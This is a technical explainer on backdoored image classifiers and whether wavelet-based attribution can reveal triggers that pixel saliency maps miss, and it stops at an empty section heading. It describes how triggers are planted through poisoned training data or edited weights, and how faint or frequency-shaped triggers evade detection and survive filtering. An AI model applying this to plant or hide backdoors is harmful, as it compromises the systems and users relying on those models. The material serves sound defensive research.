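# Can wavelet attribution reveal backdoor triggers that pixel saliency maps miss?

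## Backdoors, saliency maps and the question

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model. The classifier labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a particular change, called the trigger, it outputs the label the attacker chose. Some triggers are easy to see, such as a sticker on a road sign. Others are faint patterns that cover the whole image, and a person may not notice them even when comparing the altered image with the original side by side.

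Engineers often use a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel for its part in a prediction, to find out why a classifier gave a label. A backdoor trigger in the form of a sticker should stand out on such a map. The effect of a faint pattern across the whole image is much less clear, because each pixel carries only a little of the trigger. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as coefficients sorted by scale and position. Wavelet attribution scores those coefficients instead of the pixels, and the question is whether it exposes triggers that a pixel map misses. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies wavelet attribution to a backdoored classifier, so the answer has to come from the mathematics and from related experiments.

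*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports triggers for vision-language models, which take an image together with a text prompt. The triggers shift no pixel by more than 4 brightness levels out of 256, yet succeed on 93–100% of images in content moderation and 78–100% in text reading. *FreqDoor* (2026) also attacks vision-language models, using a trigger in the frequency domain.

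### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The attacker picks a target class, which is the label the backdoor should produce, then stamps the trigger onto some of the training images and changes their labels to that class. Training then runs as normal, and the network learns both the real task and to predict the target class when the trigger is present.

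In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues put a small white square in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images. The square measured 4×4 pixels, about 2% of the picture. If the target class is 4, the backdoored model classifies a 7 as a 4 when the square is present and as a 7 otherwise.

Three numbers describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger; Wang and colleagues used between 10% and 20% across their tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, here 99.90%. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly, here 98.54%, against 98.88% for a model with no backdoor. To suspect a backdoor from clean accuracy, a customer would have to notice that drop of 0.34 percentage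 points. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, which used a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A validation set holds only clean images, so a good score on it does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

Papers compute these figures differently. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, defines ASR over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. Dabholkar and colleagues count only the images that the model would have treated differently without the trigger, which is the safer choice. Poisoning rates need the same care. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, poison only images that already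 belong to the target class and leave every label unchanged, so checking the labels reveals no error. They give the poisoning rate as a share of that class, so a rate of 30% for the threes in MNIST means that roughly 3% of the training set is poisoned.

A higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor easier to learn and to detect, but it may matter less than one would expect. For *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models with varying settings and found that trigger size had more influence than the poisoning rate.

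An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing a trained network's weights directly, without poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues mentioned this possibility in passing, and *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrated it. Auditing the training set will not reveal such a backdoor. Attribution needs only the trained model and an image, so in principle it applies however the backdoor was inserted.

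### Patches and diffuse triggers

The white square fits a formula that Wang and colleagues use for triggers in general:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the poisoned sample, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The square is a patch trigger. Its t is white and its m is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern replaces the image in the corner and leaves the rest unchanged.

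Faint patterns are easier to write as a sum:

x′ = x + δ

Barni and colleagues added the sinusoidal pattern δ(i, j) = 20 · sin(2π · 6j/32), where i is the row and j is the column, to 32×32 colour images of traffic signs. The pattern forms vertical stripes that brighten and darken the image six times from left to right, by at most 20 levels. They describe it as almost, but not perfectly, invisible, and in many cases they had to strengthen it at test time to activate the backdoor. A trigger like this, which covers most or all of the image at low amplitude, is a diffuse trigger.

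The two formulas overlap. Any patch can be written as a difference δ = m · (t − x), which depends on the underlying image, and a mask with the value 0.1 at every pixel blends the trigger faintly over the whole picture. A patch trigger differs from a diffuse one in how far it extends. Some triggers, such as a slight geometric warp, are awkward to write in either form. The warp still has a difference δ = x′ − x, but that difference changes with every image.

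The energy of a trigger is the sum of its squared pixel changes. On a 32×32 sign, a 4×4 white square over black pixels has an energy of 16 × 255², or about 1.04 million, in each colour channel. The faint stripes have an energy of 1,024 × 20²/2, or about 205,000. That is a fifth of the square's energy spread over 64 times the area, so the square has over 300 times as much energy per pixel as the stripes.

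Stripes also have a spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, which a heatmap has no axis for. Six cycles over 32 pixels is 6/32, or about 0.19 cycles per pixel, so each cycle is a little over five pixels wide. Frequency ranges from 0, for uniform brightness, to 0.5 in each direction. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that the limit is 0.5 because the shortest possible cycle needs two pixels, one light and one dark. A white square contains many frequencies because it has sharp edges and a flat interior.

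A diffuse trigger can be low-frequency. For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues replaced the stripes with a ramp that brightens steadily from the left edge to the right. Like the stripes, the ramp covers the whole image, but nearly all of its energy is at the lowest frequencies.

### Attribution over pixels

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. When the features are pixels, the scores form a saliency map. The oldest of the three methods that matter here is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score S that the network gives to one class and asked how fast it changes when a pixel changes:

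M(i, j) = max over colour channels of |∂S/∂x(i, j)|

Each saliency map is specific to one image and one class. It approximates the network as linear near that image, using the derivative as the weight on each pixel.

That approximation can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), starts from a baseline input b, typically a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

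IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a(x − b))/∂xᵢ da

F is the model's output for the class, and i indexes the features. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. The input moved by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in F. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

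The choice of baseline matters a lot for backdoors. With a black baseline, IG divides the score among everything in the picture, including the trigger and the road sign. A researcher who has the clean version of a poisoned sample can use it as the baseline instead. Then xᵢ − bᵢ is exactly δᵢ, and the attributions add up to the change in score that the trigger caused. Defenders in the field can rarely do this because they usually don't have the clean version.

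Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each a grid that records where one filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by the average gradient of the class score y over its Z positions, add the weighted maps together and keep the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

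L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The heatmap L has the same resolution as the layer, which is 14×14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network. Software then enlarges it to the size of the picture. On a 224×224 input, each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels, wide enough to contain three full cycles of a stripe pattern at 0.19 cycles per pixel.

### Three questions inside one

Whether wavelet attribution reveals what pixel maps miss depends on three things, and the answers need not agree:

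1. Does the trigger's energy sit at particular scales?
2. Does the model rely on the trigger at those scales?
3. Does a pixel map fail to show this?

Anyone with the trigger δ can transform it to see which frequency bands hold its energy, without using a model. Testing whether the model relies on a particular band requires changing that band in a poisoned sample and measuring the effect on the target score. Whether a pixel saliency map fails depends on the method, the baseline and what counts as "showing" a trigger.

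There is good evidence that a model can rely on only part of a trigger's energy, at least in the spatial domain. Wang and colleagues searched their backdoored models for the smallest pattern that would still send images to the target class. In a face recognition model with a 24×24 square as its trigger, the recovered mask had a total weight of 171, compared with 576 for the original. The recovered patterns sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class in every model they tried. They suggest that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and add that their search penalises size, which prunes redundant pixels. Either way, the model did not need the whole square. Similarly, a trigger with energy at several scales could activate the backdoor through only one of them, and a wavelet analysis of δ would then point to scales that the model does not use.

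Wavelet attribution could also fail the third question's test in two ways. IG works at full pixel resolution, so it might already show the stripes, leaving nothing for wavelets to reveal. Or the pixel map might be blank for a reason unrelated to scale. If the target score is flat, as in the ReLU example, the gradient is zero with respect to both the pixels and any wavelet coefficient at the same point.

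### What a defender wants to know

Defenders may need to do three different things with a suspect classifier. The first is to flag poisoned images as they arrive, which is measured by the true positive rate (the share of poisoned images flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of clean images flagged by mistake). The second is to locate the trigger in a suspicious image, so that someone can remove it or recognise it elsewhere. The third and hardest is to judge whether a model has a backdoor when no trigger is known and only clean images are available.

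Wang and colleagues looked for backdoors without using any poisoned samples. For each class, they optimised a mask and a pattern that would send clean images to that class, kept the mask as small as they could, and flagged the model if one class needed an unusually small mask. This method assumes that the trigger covers little of the image. Full-width stripes break that assumption, although the search might still find a compact pattern that works as a substitute. Dabholkar and colleagues had a language-model agent inspect the weights of their models without running them on any images. The agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. However, those backdoors were localised edits to the weights, so the result may not carry over to backdoors learned from poisoned data.

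Attribution is poorly suited to this last task because it explains one prediction on one image. In a clean image the trigger is absent, so it contributes nothing for pixel or wavelet attribution to find. The plain gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes, may also miss the trigger on a clean image. In their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and a ReLU neuron that is switched off passes no gradient back. A defender can still add patterns of various frequencies to clean images and record how the model reacts, but this measures the model's sensitivity to those frequencies, not the contribution of anything in the original image. Wavelet attribution can reveal a trigger only if someone first supplies a poisoned sample or a candidate trigger.

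## How a wavelet transform separates an image by scale

A discrete wavelet transform (DWT) replaces the pixels of an image with an equal number of coefficients, each tied to a position, a scale and an orientation. An inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly. A colour image needs one transform per channel. The simplest version, the Haar transform, uses only addition, subtraction and halving.

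### One block of four pixels

The Haar transform cuts the image into 2×2 blocks. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes four numbers:

LL = (a + b + c + d)/2

HL = (a − b + c − d)/2

LH = (a + b − c − d)/2

HH = (a − b − c + d)/2

LL is twice the average brightness of the block. HL subtracts the right column from the left, so it is large at a vertical edge. LH subtracts the bottom row from the top, so it is large at a horizontal edge. HH compares the two diagonals. L stands for a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation, and H for a high-pass filter, which keeps rapid variation. Here the first letter refers to the horizontal direction and the second to the vertical, though some software swaps the names LH and HL.

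The same kind of arithmetic recovers the pixels from the coefficients. For example, a = (LL + HL + LH + HH)/2 and b = (LL − HL + LH − HH)/2.

The LL values from all the blocks form a half-size copy of the image, and the other three sets of values are the detail subbands of level 1. To get level 2, the transform repeats the calculation on the half-size copy and leaves the level 1 details unchanged. The details at each level contain what the image loses when it is reduced to the next coarser copy. *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition* (Mallat, 1989) describes the general method, which applies a low-pass and a high-pass filter along the rows and then the columns, keeping every second sample each time. Different pairs of filters give different wavelets. When Mallat transformed a white square on a black background, one subband had large coefficients along the horizontal edges, another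 along the vertical edges and the third at the corners.

### An edge at two levels

Take a 4×4 image in which every row reads 0, 8, 8, 8. It has one vertical edge, between the first and second columns.

At level 1, both blocks on the left have 0s in their left column and 8s in their right, so each gives LL = 8, HL = −8, LH = 0 and HH = 0. The two blocks on the right are uniform, so they give LL = 16 and no details. Both rows of the half-size copy are therefore 8, 16.

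At level 2, that copy is a single block, which gives LL = 48/2 = 24 and HL = (8 − 16 + 8 − 16)/2 = −8. The other two coefficients are again zero. The transform has turned sixteen pixels into four nonzero coefficients (24, −8, −8 and −8) and twelve zeros.

Reconstruction starts at the coarsest level. The level 2 values give (24 − 8)/2 = 8 for the left column of the half-size copy and (24 + 8)/2 = 16 for the right. Each left-hand block has LL = 8 and HL = −8, which gives pixels of (8 − 8)/2 = 0 and (8 + 8)/2 = 8. The right-hand blocks' detail values are all zero, so all their pixels are 16/2 = 8. This recovers the original rows.

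The transform also preserves energy, the sum of squared values. The image has twelve pixels with the value 8, for an energy of 12 × 64 = 768. The coefficients have the same energy, 24² + 3 × 8² = 768. This holds for any block because, in LL² + HL² + LH² + HH², each squared pixel appears four times with a factor of ¼ and the cross terms cancel. A transform with this property is orthonormal, and it lets an analyst calculate the share of a pattern's energy in each subband. Some popular wavelets, including those in the JPEG 2000 image format, are not orthonormal, so their shares are approximate.

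The transform is also linear, so if x′ = x + δ, the coefficients of x′ are those of x plus those of δ. The energies do not simply add, because squaring the sum produces a cross term containing the product of the two coefficients.

### Frequency bands and coefficient counts

Each level corresponds roughly to a band of spatial frequencies. The finest pattern that pixels can hold has 0.5 cycles per pixel. The half-size copy has the same limit measured in its own, larger pixels, which is 0.25 cycles per original pixel. Level 1 details therefore hold the frequencies from 0.25 to 0.5, and the band halves with each further level. For a 32×32 image the full transform looks like this:

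| Part | Approximate band (cycles per pixel) | Region behind each Haar coefficient | Coefficients | Share of all coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 details | 0.25–0.5 | 2×2 pixels | 768 | 75% |
| Level 2 details | 0.125–0.25 | 4×4 | 192 | 18.75% |
| Level 3 details | 0.0625–0.125 | 8×8 | 48 | 4.7% |
| Level 4 details | 0.031–0.0625 | 16×16 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Level 5 details | 0.016–0.031 | 32×32 | 3 | 0.3% |
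| Remaining LL | below 0.016 | 32×32 | 1 | 0.1% |

In two dimensions, HH is the only detail subband that covers high frequencies in both directions. The other two cover high frequencies in one direction and low frequencies in the other. At level 1, for example, HL covers horizontal frequencies above 0.25 and vertical frequencies below it.

The last column matters when judging a claim that a pattern is concentrated at fine scales, because a pattern with 75% of its energy in level 1 is no more concentrated there than white noise. White noise changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount, and on average it puts 75% of its energy in level 1 because 75% of the coefficients are there. The lecture slides *Wavelet Methods for Time Series Analysis* give the reason: an orthonormal transform turns white Gaussian noise into white Gaussian noise of the same variance, so every coefficient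 has the same expected energy.

### Position against frequency

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each of which covers the whole picture. The cosine transform does the same with cosines alone. Both separate frequencies more sharply than a wavelet transform does, but no single coefficient corresponds to a particular location. A lone bright pixel in a 32×32 image contributes with equal magnitude to all 1,024 Fourier coefficients. In the Haar transform, it affects only 16 coefficients: three at each of the five levels, plus the final LL. The Fourier transform is also invertible, so it preserves the pixel's position, but that information is in the relative phases of all the waves. JPEG compression applies the cosine transform to 8×8 blocks separately, which ties each coefficient to a block.

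Neither description is better for every pattern. The same slides compare three signals of 128 samples and count how many coefficients each basis needs to bring the relative squared error below 1%:

| Basis | Sine wave | Short bump | Wave plus bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 2 | 29 | 28 |
| Individual samples | 105 | 9 | 75 |
| Wavelet | 22 | 14 | 21 |

The wavelet basis ranks second on the pure wave and on the bump, and first on the mixture. Individual samples, the one-dimensional equivalent of pixels, rank last on the wave. However, some triggers are a single sine wave over the whole image, and a Fourier transform would isolate those far better than wavelets could.

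Wavelets are a compromise because no pattern can be narrow in both position and frequency. The lecture notes *Ch. 15 Wavelet-Based Compression* give the limit as Δt · Δf ≥ 1/(4π), where Δt is the spread in time (for an image, in position) and Δf is the spread in frequency. A pattern with a spread of one pixel has a frequency spread of at least 0.08 cycles per pixel, and reducing the frequency spread to 0.01 requires a spread of about eight pixels. The compromise changes with each level of a wavelet transform. Level 1 locates a feature to within two pixels, but in a frequency band 0.25 cycles per pixel wide. Level 3 narrows the band to a quarter of that width, but locates the feature only to within eight pixels.

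In *Wavelets for a Vision*, Mallat (1996) described this trade-off in edge detection. At fine scales, image noise produced many false edge points. Smoothing at coarser scales removed most of them but also moved the real edges.

### Leakage and the choice of wavelet

The bands in the table above are nominal. As Pollock notes in *Dyadic Wavelets Analysis*, a wavelet's frequency content can extend beyond its band, and the wavelet itself can extend beyond its cell in space.

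The Haar wavelet leaks a lot of energy between levels. For example, a row that repeats 2, −1, −1 is a wave with one cycle every three pixels. Its frequency of 0.33 cycles per pixel is well inside the level 1 band. Six pixels of this row have an energy of 12. Haar pairs them as (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), and the differences within the pairs are 3, −3 and 0. In one dimension the transform divides each difference by √2, so the level 1 energy is (9 + 9 + 0)/2 = 9. The remaining quarter of the energy goes to coarser levels, although the wave contains nothing at those frequencies.

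Longer filters leak less energy into other levels. For the same wave, the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies's length-4 filters put 84% of the energy in level 1, and her length-14 filters put 98% there. But longer filters locate features less precisely, because each coefficient depends on more pixels. With length-14 filters, a coefficient depends on a stretch of 14 pixels at level 1 and 40 at level 2. Since 40 pixels is wider than a 32-pixel image, the result also depends on how the software extends the image past its borders.

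The shape of the wavelet also affects which scales show detail. A row that brightens steadily, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, gives a nonzero Haar detail in every block because neighbouring pixels always differ. The length-4 Daubechies wavelet gives zero detail on such a row, except at the borders. An analyst using Haar could therefore report fine-scale content throughout a smooth gradient where an analyst using Daubechies would report almost none. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), who attribute predictions to wavelet coefficients in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, say that the choice of wavelet determines which structures stand out and should depend on the application. An analyst can check a finding about scale by repeating the analysis with a second wavelet.

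All these transforms separate orientations only coarsely. HH is large for a diagonal line in either direction. The block with 1s at a and d gives +1, and the block with 1s at b and c gives −1, so the size of the coefficient does not distinguish the two diagonals. The sign does not reliably distinguish them either, because it also flips when a line moves by one pixel.

### Shift variance

If the edge in the 4×4 image moves one pixel to the right, every row becomes 0, 0, 8, 8. The edge then falls between blocks instead of inside them, so every block is uniform and all the level 1 details are zero. At level 2, HL is −16. The one-pixel move cuts the level 1 detail energy from 128 to 0 and raises the level 2 detail energy from 64 to 256, even though the edge is as sharp as before.

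This sensitivity to position, called shift variance, comes from keeping only every second sample. Longer filters do not remove it. In *The Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform*, Selesnick, Baraniuk and Kingsbury (2005) applied length-14 Daubechies filters to a single spike, and the spike's energy at one scale rose from 0.046 to 0.085 when they moved it by four samples. Mallat (1996) wrote that shift variance was why wavelet bases had not yet found any application in visual pattern recognition, since an object's coefficients depend on its position.

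A pattern that always occupies the same pixels always produces the same coefficients. But cropping one column from the left of the image can move the pattern's energy between levels.

One remedy is to keep every sample. The coefficients of the resulting undecimated transform shift with the image, but every subband needs a full-size set of them. Selesnick and colleagues recommend an option that needs less storage, which runs two wavelet transforms side by side and treats their outputs as the real and imaginary parts of complex coefficients. With this method, the energy for the two spikes was 0.1237 and 0.1238. In two dimensions, it needs four times as many coefficients as there are pixels. Both remedies produce more coefficients than pixels, so the simple energy accounting of the Haar example no longer applies directly.

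### Wavelet packets

A standard DWT splits only the LL subband at each level, so its widest band covers the highest frequencies. Two fine patterns at 0.3 and 0.45 cycles per pixel both fall in level 1, and later levels don't separate them. Wavelet packets split the detail subbands too. After two full rounds, an image has 16 subbands of equal size, each 0.125 cycles per pixel wide in both directions, and the two patterns fall into different ones. But after the second split, each detail coefficient describes a 4×4 region instead of a 2×2 one.

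An analyst can also split some subbands and leave others whole. In *On the Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Packet and M-Band Transforms*, Bayram and Selesnick describe the result as a dictionary of bases that can be searched for the one that best suits a given signal. An image has 17 possible bases with up to two rounds of splitting and 83,522 with up to three. With so many choices, a search on a single image may well find a basis in which noise looks like structure, so any basis chosen this way needs testing on other images. Bayram and Selesnick also point out that wavelet packets are as shift-variant as the ordinary DWT.

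### Denoising and texture analysis

Engineers have long used wavelets to find structure at particular scales, and denoising is the best understood case. Donoho's *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, first presented in 1992, analyses a method that transforms the noisy signal, pulls every detail coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount t, and inverts the transform. Any coefficient smaller than t in magnitude becomes zero. With t = 3, a coefficient of 10 becomes 7 and a coefficient of 2 becomes 0.

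The usual threshold is σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of samples. For a 32×32 image, this is about 3.7σ. When σ is unknown, the slides on time series estimate it by dividing the median absolute value of the level 1 coefficients by 0.6745, assuming that most of the detail at this finest scale is noise. A few large values have little effect on a median. In the slides' example, two of the nine coefficients are very large and come from the signal, but the estimate stays at 1.82 regardless of their size.

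Donoho proved that, with high probability, the denoised signal is at least as smooth as the true one. He also proved that its average error is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method could guarantee across a wide range of signal types. Thresholding Fourier coefficients cannot give that error guarantee across as wide a range. The wavelet method works because these signals have a few large wavelet coefficients, while noise has many small ones. If a faint pattern is spread over many coefficients, thresholding would remove it along with the noise.

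Texture analysis uses the energy in whole subbands rather than individual large coefficients. In a 1989 paper, Mallat analyzed three synthetic textures. People can tell one of them from the other two at a glance but cannot tell those two apart. Simple statistics of the wavelet coefficients gave the same result, distinguishing the first texture by its orientation but not separating the other two. Mallat also used the ratio of energies between successive levels to estimate the fractal dimension of an artificial cloud image, which measures its roughness. The estimate was within 3% of the true value of 2.5.

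Finding the boundary between two textures is harder, because the energy at a given scale and orientation varies a lot even within a single texture. Most of the programs in Mallat's 1996 survey smoothed out this variation by averaging the energy over a neighbourhood, which blurs the boundary. He judged their experimental results good but the methods "quite ad hoc", and wrote that nobody knew precisely which classes of texture they could separate.

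## Where ordinary triggers lie across wavelet scales

Attackers usually choose a trigger because it is easy to stamp onto an image or hard for people to notice, without considering its frequency. If such triggers still ended up at similar scales, a defender would know which wavelet levels to check first. But the energy of the triggers themselves varies much more from level to level than published spectra seem to suggest. Those spectra show strong high-frequency content for many different triggers, but they describe the whole image, including the trigger.

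### Spectra of poisoned images

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined eight triggers. Four change a small area: the white square from *BadNets*, another square, a pasted natural picture, and an optimised pattern that alters few pixels. Three cover most or all of the image: a watermark, a faintly blended Hello Kitty cartoon, and an optimised low-amplitude perturbation. The eighth uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, to change a face, for example by adding a smile.

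Zeng and colleagues applied the cosine transform to whole images and averaged the results over 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs, and 1,000 from PubFig, a dataset of faces that they used at 224×224. They used CIFAR-10 for seven of the triggers and PubFig for six. In clean images, the average coefficient shrank steadily as frequency increased. Images with any of the triggers had strong high-frequency components, as did triggered images from two traffic-sign datasets. They then trained a detector on such spectra and designed a smooth trigger that avoids these high-frequency artefacts.

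These averages combine the trigger with the image underneath. Zeng and colleagues cite a rule that the spectrum of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so a clean image's spectrum is about 64 times smaller at 0.4 cycles per pixel than at 0.05. A trigger that adds the same amount at both frequencies will hardly show at the lower one and may dominate at the higher one. A visible high-frequency artefact therefore does not mean that most of the trigger's energy is at high frequencies.

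They explain the artefacts differently for each kind of trigger. A small patch is narrow in position, so its spectrum is wide. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes the same argument about a 3×3 trigger in a 32×32 image. The argument is sound, but a wide spectrum includes low frequencies as well as high ones. A watermark has little correlation with the pixels around it, which creates abrupt changes. The optimised low-amplitude perturbation is itself high-frequency. In GAN-made triggers, the artefacts come from upsampling, where the generator enlarges a small internal grid into a full picture. Upsampling would presumably also leave artefacts in GAN-made faces that carry no trigger.

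### A square on and off the grid

Suppose a trigger brightens a 2×2 square in an 8×8 image by one unit per pixel, and the square coincides with one Haar block. The trigger's energy is 4. At level 1, the block gives LL = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2 and its detail coefficients are all zero, so the details hold none of the energy. The half-size copy contains a single 2 and is otherwise zero. At level 2, the block around that 2 gives four coefficients of magnitude 1. Three of them are details, which hold 3 of the 4 units of energy, or 75%. The last unit splits the same way at level 3, into three details with 18.75% of the energy and a remainder with 6.25%.

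Moving the square one pixel diagonally puts its four pixels in four different blocks, each with one 1 and three 0s. Every coefficient in those blocks has magnitude ½, so each block has 3 × ¼ = 0.75 units of detail energy. The total detail energy is therefore 3 of the square's 4 units, and level 1's share rises from 0% to 75%. Moving the square one pixel horizontally or vertically instead raises the share to 50%. By contrast, a Fourier transform puts about a third of the square's energy above 0.25 cycles per pixel in at least one direction, wherever the square is.

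A one-pixel checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts one unit has all of its energy in level 1 HH. Every 2×2 block contains 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, which gives HH = 2 and zeros elsewhere. Moving the pattern by one pixel only flips the signs. A checkerboard that brightens alternate pixels and leaves the others unchanged also raises the average brightness, which puts half its energy in the final LL.

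Current papers still use small squares under the name BadNets. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) stamps a white 3×3 patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses a coloured 2×2 square. The same Haar arithmetic on a 32×32 image gives these shares of energy:

| Pattern added to the image | Level 1 | Level 2 | Coarser |
|---|---|---|---|
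| 2×2 square, flush with a corner | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 2×2 square, one pixel in from both edges | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 3×3 square, flush with a corner | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| 3×3 square, in the centre | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| 4×4 square, flush with a corner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4 square, one pixel in from both edges | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Single pixel, anywhere | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 100% | 0% | 0% |

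The 3×3 square always has 31% of its energy in level 1, because three pixels in a row fill one pair and half of another. The level with the most energy still depends on the square's position. A single pixel's energy is divided among the levels in the same proportions as white noise.

These figures assume a uniform change, which a real patch makes only where the pixels underneath are uniform.

We can infer little from the jump from 0% to 75% about how a network processes the square. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to recognising their triggers. If the square moves by one pixel, a filter that slides across the image one pixel at a time produces the same response one pixel further along. Larger moves can change the response of the network as a whole. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a patch in the top left corner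 also reacted to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Filtering experiments test more directly whether a model needs a patch's fine detail, and the results are mixed. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) filtered or compressed poisoned CIFAR-10 images before classifying them. A 3×3 Gaussian blur cut the ASR of BadNets from 98.78% to 15.11%, but a 3×3 Wiener filter, which also smooths the image, left it at 96.02%, and JPEG compression at quality 50 left it at 92.59%. *LADDER* (2024) likewise found that the patch's frequency pattern survives JPEG but not a Gaussian filter.

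All three operations reduce fine detail, so knowing that the trigger is high-frequency is not enough to predict which one disables it. JPEG mainly discards small coefficients, and a Wiener filter typically smooths less where local contrast is high, so a bright patch can survive both. The blur also reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.02% to 66.17%, so part of its effect may be general damage to the image.

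### Stripes

Later papers call the sinusoidal trigger of Barni and colleagues SIG. Its formula gives six cycles across the image, so its frequency per pixel depends on the width:

| Image width | Cycles per pixel | Nominal level |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.188 | 2 |
| 64 pixels | 0.094 | 3 |
| 128 pixels | 0.047 | 4 |
| 224 pixels | 0.027 | 5 |

The stripes do not vary from top to bottom, so their energy is entirely in the HL subbands. The Haar transform spreads it over several levels, though. For a wave of frequency f, the shares in the first two levels are:

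level 1: sin²(πf)

level 2: cos²(πf) · sin²(2πf)

On a 32-pixel image, Haar puts 31% of the trigger's energy in level 1, 59% in level 2 and the remaining 10% in coarser levels. If the image wraps around at its borders, the level 2 share rises to 73% with length-4 Daubechies filters and to 93% with length-14 filters. On a 224-pixel image, Haar puts half of the energy in level 5 and a third in level 4.

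Shifting the SIG stripes sideways on a 32-pixel image does not change the shares in levels 1 and 2, whereas moving the 2×2 square does. Strengthening the stripes at test time, as Barni and colleagues often had to, multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so all the shares stay the same. SIG is therefore much easier to place among the wavelet scales than a small patch, provided the analyst knows the image size.

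The brightness ramp that Barni and colleagues used for handwritten digits is at the other, coarse end of the range. On a 28×28 digit, less than 0.1% of its energy is in level 1 of the Haar transform. They thought a network would struggle to detect the ramp among the texture of traffic sign images, and their tests confirmed this, so they used the stripes there instead. The content of the images therefore influenced the trigger's scale, even though nobody was trying to target a frequency band.

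### Blended patterns

The name Blend covers several triggers with different spectra. The original attack, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixed either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into the image. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* uses the cartoon on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but noise on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* blends its 3×3 patch into the corner with a weight of 0.2. This changes the image exactly a fifth as much as the solid patch does, so the blended trigger has 1/25 of the energy, split across the wavelet levels in the same proportions.

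The noise is mostly in level 1, while the cartoon has large flat areas that put energy at coarse scales. In the original experiments with 115 poisoned samples, a blend ratio of 0.02 was enough for the cartoon to reach an ASR of 83%, whereas the noise needed a ratio of 0.2. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon was clearly visible as a watermark, while the noise was still hard to see.

With a blend weight of 0.2, Blend produces 0.8 times the clean image plus 0.2 times the pattern. If the pattern is an unrelated photograph with the same average spectrum, the result has 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times the clean energy at every frequency, so the shape of the spectrum is unchanged. Zeng and colleagues attribute Blend's high-frequency artefacts to the mixing of two unrelated images, which could make neighbouring pixels differ more, but this calculation does not support that as a general explanation. Any excess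 at high frequencies must come from something else, most likely the hard outlines of the cartoon.

An analyst who subtracts the clean image to isolate the trigger is left with 0.2 · (t − x), where t is the pattern and x the clean image, so the result includes a faint negative of the clean image. If t is noise with the same variance as x, and x has hardly any of its variance at fine scales, the level 1 share of the difference is about 38%, ignoring overall brightness, compared with 75% for the noise alone.

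### Warping and colour quantisation

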